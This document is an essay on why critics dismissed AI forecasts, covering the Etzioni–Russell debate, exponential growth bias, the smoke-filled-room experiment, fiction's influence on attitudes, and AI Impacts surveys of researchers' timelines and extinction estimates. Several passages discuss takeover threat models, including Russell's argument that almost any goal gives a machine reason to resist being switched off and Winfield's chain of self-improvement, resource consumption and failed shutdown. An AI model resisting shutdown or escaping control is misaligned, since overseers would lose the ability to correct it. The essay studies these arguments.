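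Some people who worried about advanced AI expected it later than their critics might have guessed. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start because they thought the work would take several decades.

Confusion over this point led to a public argument in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that experts did not share the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In March the scientific society AAAI sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous question on his behalf, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it.

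| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | 0% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He argued that more than 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and that few experts therefore saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat in his poll. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known people warning of the danger. Bostrom had explicitly declined to argue that a breakthrough was near. He had also asked highly cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance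 that it would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his poll as unique data, agreed that journalists had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and added that "time will tell".

Dafoe and Russell were right on their main point, that Etzioni had collected timelines and reported them as opinions about risk. But they went slightly too far in suggesting he could have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. The fellows' forecasts have held up so far. None of them chose the option that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without a system that met Bostrom's definition.

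Ng's argument is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2015. AI systems now solve research problems that very few people could solve, so human-level AI no longer looks centuries away. Ng could still argue that evil AI is remote, because progress in mathematics does not show that a machine will turn against people. But researchers can now test very capable systems directly, so it is hard to claim that they can do nothing useful about the risk.

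### No path from present methods

Some critics doubted rapid progress because of how AI programs worked. In his 1965 RAND report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the approach of the time, in which researchers mostly wrote programs that followed explicit rules. AI researchers largely ignored or misrepresented him, but Muehlhauser thinks he was mostly right, and for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also had doubts about existing computers, and suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of machine in which no single component had a simple job of its own. Neural networks, which now do both, fit that description well.

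Fifty years later, Ng and Brooks had similar doubts about neural networks. Ng told Splinter that translation programs had "read" practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese but translated far worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of those texts. He inferred that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

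Brooks argued that a program that labels photographs of cats does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company he co-founded, does not know that people or houses exist. He did not expect faster computers to fix this. Aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and they needed new mathematics to do it. He thought AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) warned that people who see a machine do one task well credit it with the broader abilities a person would need for it.

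The philosopher Don Howard made an economic argument in *Apocalyptomania*, his reply to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk. He observed that companies were building separate systems for driving, translation and medical diagnosis because customers wanted specialised tools. He saw no commercial reason for a universal AI and wrote that nobody was trying to build one. This was wrong even in 2017, because DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build one.

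Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still dominate them.

Dafoe and Russell answered critics who thought human-level AI impossible or nearly so with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In September 1933 he dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that such errors are common. Simon's chess prediction is an equally good example of an expert expecting too much.

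The critics were right that progress would need new ideas but wrong about how long those ideas would take. In 2017, two years after Ng's interview, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation that introduced the design behind today's large language models. These models still learn from far more text than anyone could read, so the difference Ng noticed remains, but they can translate well, write software and prove theorems. Howard's forecast of separate tools for separate tasks was the least accurate, since people now use a single chatbot for all of these.

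Brooks has scored his own forecasts every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that they have "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. He counts language models as a success on both points, though he admits he had no idea what the big thing would be. This score is generous, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning, the technology he had expected something else to replace.

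The argument that present methods lead nowhere has failed for much intellectual work, but it still has some force for physical work. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reported in July 2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. He also had not seen one that could reliably help an elderly person with even a single task, such as getting out of bed.

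### Human drives in machines

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) accepted that machines could think, since he saw reasoning as a form of calculation that a machine can carry out as well as a brain. But he objected that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find a way to a goal and does not require a wish to dominate. In a later essay, he added that despots and serial killers are products of a particular history, which machines do not share. He also thought that disaster stories spread easily because they always find a worried audience.

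LeCun argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, and in 2023 he called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it".

Russell replied with Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, so the machine does not need instincts to resist its operators. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had been in this debate for years without answering the point.

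Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that it might well understand this. But if its goal left out something that people value, it would have no reason to treat the loss as a problem, just as a self-driving car does not start refusing to go to certain addresses when it gets better at driving.

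In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's list of what must happen before a catastrophe: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand itself fully, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Shermer argued that the chain breaks if any link fails. This is true, but the overall chance depends on how likely each step is. If each of the five steps has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Catastrophe might also happen in another way, for example without any self-improvement.

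Pinker's argument was not about capability, so rapid progress does not refute it. Russell's reply does not prove that real systems will resist their operators, because it describes a machine that pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly, and real systems may not. Researchers have to study how AI systems behave to find out whether they will resist. LeCun's assurance is easier to doubt because it depends on developers recognising an unsafe design in time and every competitor then avoiding it.

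### Attention to present harms

Howard also argued that talk of an apocalypse distracts from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. He objected to the reasoning that, because extinction is infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Every invention carries some tiny risk of an unimagined catastrophe, he argued, so by this logic people should never invent anything.

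Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* continued the complaint about attention, naming discrimination, privacy and labour rights as neglected subjects. One of them, the former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, thought the wording of survey questions about extinction itself promoted the idea of an existential threat. Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions left out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns are not ignoring the value of cheap electricity.

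Howard's point about infinities applies to arguments that rely on a minuscule probability, but not to Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten, though that estimate may be wrong. Howard gave no evidence that concern about extinction had reduced concern about policing or surveillance. He could be right, and faster progress in AI does not settle the question, but it does make some of his examples more pressing. Ng told Splinter that he worried more about jobs than about evil machines, and the threat to jobs grows as AI becomes more capable.

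### What became of the critics

Yoshua Bengio said in 2015 that people in his field worried about fear-mongering. By 2023 he had changed his mind, and Taylor reports that he felt "lost" as he saw AI turning into a possible threat. Geoffrey Hinton, who had not been a prominent critic, left Google that year to speak openly about the dangers. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, who in June 2023 still called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun did say there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. All three had helped to invent the technology and had watched the same progress, so ignorance of how it works can hardly explain their disagreement about the danger.

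Brooks remains a sceptic, but he now writes more about how slowly technology spreads. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued in August 2026 that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature, that even software usually takes twenty years or more to be widely adopted, and that reshaping an economy takes over fifty. He thinks people see fast progress in the laboratory and expect the economy to change at the same speed. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology in his examples.

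## Do common habits of thought explain the dismissal?

People who took the warnings seriously have often attributed their critics' doubts to psychology. They say people cannot picture exponential growth, reject anything that sounds strange, and wait for others to look worried first. Psychologists have measured some of these habits in the laboratory, but hardly anyone has measured them in people who were judging AI. Even a well-documented bias explains only why someone might make a mistake, not whether they made one. The writer C. S. Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong.

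### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the original experiment in 1975. They showed participants a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000. Nine in ten participants estimated less than half of that.

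Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarised the error in a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of *e*^*b* each year, people extrapolate as if the factor were *αe*^(*βb*). Here *α* is a general willingness to name large numbers, usually 1 or a little more, and *β* is the share of the exponent that people perceive. For most participants *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so with *α* at 1 a typical participant who saw numbers would perceive yearly growth of 22% when the index was growing by 172%, and would predict an index of about 400.

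The same error would have a large effect on forecasts of AI. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length that AI systems can complete in about half of attempts. Suppose this length starts at one minute and doubles every seven months. After 60 months it would be 2^(60/7), or about 380 minutes. Someone who drew a straight line through the first 14 months, when the length rises from one minute to four, would expect about 14 minutes.

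| Months from the start | Doubling every seven months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 7 | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 14 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 28 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 42 | 64 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 380 minutes | 14 minutes |

The two forecasts are almost the same for more than a year, but by the end one is for a task of more than six hours and the other is for a task of a quarter of an hour.

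Education only partly protects people from this error. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies in which people with advanced mathematical training also made it, and others in which non-experts overrated their ability to estimate growth. The difficulty seems to be specific to curves. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but often underestimated exponential ones.

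People also underestimate exponential growth much less when they are given a doubling time instead of a percentage rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told 227 Swiss students, none of them from science or mathematics courses, that a disease had infected 974 people, and asked how many cases there would be in 30 days. The right answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among students who read that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 among those who read that cases doubled every three days. When the disease spread more slowly, doubling every eight days, most students who read the doubling time did not underestimate. METR reports its results as doubling times, which are the easier form for its readers to judge.

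Seeing figures more often can make people underestimate exponential growth even more. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same rise, from 3 to 148, as a series of three, five or seven figures. Students who saw seven figures made predictions about a third as high as those who saw three, apparently because the steps between figures looked smaller. People who follow every new AI model may underestimate progress for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this.

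The best evidence that the bias can change opinions about a danger comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked American online volunteers to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 46%. In a later study, all the participants learned that cases were doubling every three days. Half then estimated the next fifteen days in three-day steps, while the others estimated only the final number. The group that worked in steps gave final estimates that were 173% higher, and was more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown. Working year by year had not helped Wagenaar's participants. The three-day steps may have helped because each one was a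 single doubling.

This evidence does not show that the bias explains the dismissal of AI forecasts. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for predictions on the assumption that nothing would stop the trend, and critics of AI forecasts mostly disputed that assumption. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) nevertheless applies the bias to AI without testing anyone's beliefs, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests more cautiously that AI "may be another example". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) diagnoses "exponential blindness", also without measuring it.

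That last essay criticized *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), in which Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data. Such a curve looks exponential at first and then flattens, and by their estimate AI had already passed the point where growth begins to slow. They offered this as a sign that forecasts of continued exponential growth were fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day kept to the faster trend, which counts heavily against the S-curve. But the three researchers fit growth curves professionally and could plainly calculate exponential growth, so a bias in mental arithmetic does not explain why they disagreed about how long it would last.

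People who understand exponential growth can also underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts for 2026 when the best model could manage software tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher thought the forecasts were much too conservative. The growth rate is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record and 131 days from 2023 onwards. Over five years, a one-minute time horizon would grow to about 630 minutes at the slower rate and about 16,000 minutes at the faster one.

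The opposite error is to treat exponential growth as a law of nature. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises writers from Vernor Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for generalising from the growth of computer hardware to technology as a whole, and then assuming that the growth will continue indefinitely. Nobody has shown which error is more common among people who think about AI.

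### Strangeness and the record of past forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2007 about the absurdity heuristic, the rule of thumb that whatever sounds absurd is probably false. The rule works well for perpetual-motion machines and most miracle cures. It fails when the world changes so much that the truth sounds absurd, as an accurate description of nuclear weapons would have in 1900. Yudkowsky gave examples of the heuristic but did not measure it. An experiment would be hard to design because strange claims often have less evidence behind them, so a participant who rejects one may be responding to the lack of evidence rather than to its strangeness.

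Some critics used a more respectable method, reasoning from base rates. A forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases like the one in question, and checks how often they turned out a certain way. Early predictions that gave a date for human-level AI had failed, so a new one deserved suspicion. This is good practice, and forecasters with strong records do it deliberately.

It supports a weaker conclusion than many critics drew, however. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures, and with no other information, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of at least one success in the next *m* tries. By 2015, researchers had been working on AI for about 59 years, counting from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. If each year counts as one try, the chance of human-level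 AI in the following ten years was 10/70, or about 14%. That is low enough to justify doubting any particular date, but it does not justify saying that human-level AI is centuries away. The estimate is crude because a year of research in 2015 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1956, and counting tries by effort would make it higher.

Judgments of a forecast can also depend on which earlier forecasts it is compared with. A forecast of human-level AI can be grouped with earlier forecasts of human-level AI, but also with extrapolations of computing trends, which had a much better record. The problem is worse for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on one that came true. The failure of every past extinction prediction is therefore weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, though failed predictions of smaller disasters are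 still a fair reason to be cautious about such warnings.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on why people fail to react to an emergency. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began to come through a wall vent. Latané and Darley watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone reported it.

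| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) reported the smoke |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it |
| Three students who knew nothing of the experiment | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

A student alone had a 25% chance of not reporting the smoke. If students in groups of three had been as likely to act, all three would have sat still in under 2% of the groups (0.25³), and somebody would have reported the smoke in the other 98%. Those who didn't report it told the experimenters afterwards that they had thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour. Each had looked at the others, seen calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong.

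Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm both informs people of a fire and lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent signal for AGI, and thought researchers would go on waiting for one.

The comparison is plausible for some researchers, who had professional reasons not to sound like cranks. But the students had six minutes in a room with strangers, whereas AI researchers have had decades to read, argue and change their minds. Well-known people also warned about AI loudly and repeatedly, while none of the actors in the experiment raised the alarm. The smoke in the waiting room was real, but the two sides disagreed about whether AI research showed any comparable sign of danger in, say, 2010, so the experiment cannot show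 that the calm researchers were wrong.

### Does fiction make people dismissive or afraid?

In another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a mistake he called generalising from fictional evidence. A screenwriter chooses events because they make a good story, so a person who cites *The Terminator* as a reason to expect a war with machines is treating invented events as evidence. A person who rejects the idea of losing control of AI because it resembles the film makes the same mistake. The film's exact plot is very unlikely, as any detailed story about the future is, but that has little bearing on whether people could lose control of AI in some way.

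Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has written about popular culture and international relations, suggests a reason people draw on films in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. People judge unfamiliar events by whatever examples come to mind, he argues, and history contains hardly any examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. He did not test this explanation. He is surprised that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

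Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes for intelligent machines, each with a matching fear. People hope for very long lives but fear losing their humanity, hope for a life of ease but fear becoming obsolete, hope for machines that satisfy their desires but fear losing interest in each other, and hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rebel. Cave and Dihal also contributed to a 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which warned that popular stories could create false expectations and distract public debate from more immediate issues. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the four hopes and four fears. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The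 survey shows that the stories match people's worries, but it does not show whether the stories cause those worries.

Some legal scholarship goes further and treats fiction as a source of error in policy. It argues that decades of films about murderous computers have made audiences think badly of AI, and that lawmakers should allow for that distortion before they pause AI development or require licences for it. A pause might be hard to lift, and licences might hold back useful inventions. This argument is nearly the reverse of the complaint that films make people dismiss the danger, and it needs evidence that films have made the public as a whole more fearful.

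The most direct test concerned autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to frighten people. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, doubted this, partly because American films and television show robots in many roles other than rebels. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign did not change when the question used the phrase "killer robots".

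Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young then ran a larger experiment, described on the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Some questions used the term "killer robots" and others "autonomous weapons".

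Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they had just been reminded of it, but this held only for the keenest fans. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or military reasons. The reminder was assigned at random, so it is reasonable to think it caused the extra opposition among the fans. But people chose for themselves which films to watch over the years, and those who already distrusted military robots may have been more drawn to films in which such robots go wrong.

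The best evidence on AI in general comes from Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2020 they asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as other respondents did.

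Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. How much science fiction a person watched did not by itself predict whether they had become more or less favourable to AI. But people who watched a lot of it and followed technology news tended to become more favourable, while those who watched a lot and often talked about technology with friends or family tended to become less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI, had encouraged viewers to interpret the films in a way more favourable to AI. These combinations of habits explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes, so the findings are only suggestive.

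In a separate experiment in 2021, Bingaman and others showed people a picture and a short text that presented AI as either progress or an out-of-control danger. Support for AI was lowest among people who read about danger and saw a menacing machine such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about progress and saw a friendly robot. So a frightening image can reinforce a frightening argument, at least during a survey.

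Fiction therefore seems to raise opposition in some people and soften it in others, with little overall effect on the public. The legal argument that films have made people far too fearful has weak support. These studies measured support for a technology rather than belief in a prediction, so they provide no direct experimental evidence that the label "science fiction" made people dismiss forecasts. Nobody appears to have given two random groups the same forecast of AI progress, told one group that a critic considers it science fiction, and asked both how likely it is and how much it worries them. The two answers could easily move in opposite directions, since people can find an event less believable but more frightening to think about.

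## How have AI researchers' own expectations changed?

In December 2024, AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to arrive 19 years earlier than researchers had expected in 2016. Estimates of extinction risk had changed much less. The main evidence for both comes from four AI Impacts surveys, which asked almost the same questions each time.

### Two earlier polls

In 1972, Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, surveyed 67 computer scientists. Their median estimate was that human-level AI was 20 to 50 years away, or between 1992 and 2022.

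Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, including participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. About 31% replied. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. People who attend a conference on AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most researchers. Müller and Bostrom also defined HLMI more loosely than AI Impacts later did.

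### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts chose researchers by where they had recently published instead of hand-picking them. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. Grace and colleagues give the results of these three surveys. The team ran a fourth in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, summarises it.

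| When researchers answered | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Change since the previous survey | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 (looser definition) | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | – | – |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | – | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 1 year earlier | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 13 years earlier | 2116 |
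| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 5 years earlier | 2098 |

For the latest survey the team sent 19,874 invitations, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to time passing. The other 19 reflect a change in expectations, nearly all of it after the summer of 2022. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November is the obvious explanation, though the surveys cannot confirm it. The extra venues do not explain the drop in 2023, because respondents from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else's.

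AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers each time, so its results show how the field's opinion has moved but not how many individuals have changed their minds. That opinion may also have become harder to measure, because the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The team thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented.

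### Answers that conflict

The unexplained gap between the dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" appears in every survey. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Even the smallest gap is nearly three times the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. People can therefore cite the 2024 survey as evidence that researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon (2042 for all tasks) or that they don't (2098 for all occupations).

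The form of the question also affected the estimates, but it cannot account for the shift. In 2023, respondents expected HLMI in 17 years when the team gave them probabilities and asked for years, and in 34 years when it gave them years and asked for probabilities. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of any particular date.

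Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved only one year earlier on average, while their expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Distant dates have more room to move, so these two shifts are compatible. It is harder to explain why researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and yet expected HLMI sooner, since someone who thinks most of the steps will take longer should not usually expect to finish earlier.

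Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it and projecting that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 years they gave for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, although the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

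Opinions also vary with researchers' backgrounds. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Both groups can read the same papers, so their disagreement probably stems partly from culture or training as well as from the technical evidence.

Opinion on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion has hardly changed. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years, up from 50% in 2016.

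These conflicts suggest that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Their forecasts can also be far off, despite their expertise. Todd notes that in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

### The risk of extinction

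AI Impacts asks about extinction in two ways. Every respondent divides 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also gets one of three direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 2023 answers were:

| Outcome | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect in the long run | 5% | 38% |
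| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from it should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet researchers gave it a higher median probability, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody had to reconcile the two estimates.

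For the general question about AI advances, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median does not show that researchers became twice as worried. Across the three direct questions, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when the share giving at least 10% goes from just under half to just over half. About a quarter of respondents (26%) gave at least 25%.

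Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad effect fell from 14% to 9%. Many researchers evidently treat the date of HLMI and its danger as separate questions.

In 2023, 68% of AI researchers surveyed thought a good outcome from advanced AI was more likely than a bad one, although nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. More than half of those who answered another question said that people's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

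Researchers have changed their minds most about safety research. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. They agreed much less about the pace of development. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current pace. Opinion may have moved further by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ, though, because someone can be most optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it.

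Most AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In 2024, 83% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% or fewer thought the same of scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a separate survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. Researchers can give a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos, which are already a problem.

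### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of the survey is that worried researchers may be more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methods, Katja Grace offers several checks for this bias besides the vague invitation. About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still have been 5%.

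She also looked at who was less likely to reply. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation would make the published figures too low. These checks make a large bias unlikely but cannot rule it out. A 10% response rate is normal for such a large mailing, and better than the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues achieved, but the rate has fallen with every survey.

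Other critics object to the wording. Grace says she included "severe disempowerment" to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects, even if some people survived. She accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading, since some respondents wrote in about other disasters. Critics also suspect that people who say 5% really mean a tiny chance. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good answer for the median, though some of the people who wrote 0 or 1 may well have meant far less than 1%.

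A deeper objection is that AI researchers are not experts on extinction. They know how the systems work, but a catastrophe would also depend on governments, companies and the behaviour of machines that do not yet exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) suggests that technical knowledge could bias the answers either way. Researchers who appreciate how hard the technical problems are may give higher estimates of the risk, while those who chose to build AI for a living may be inclined to think it safe.

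Other groups give different numbers. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among experts on AI and 0.38% among superforecasters. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had altered many of the questions.

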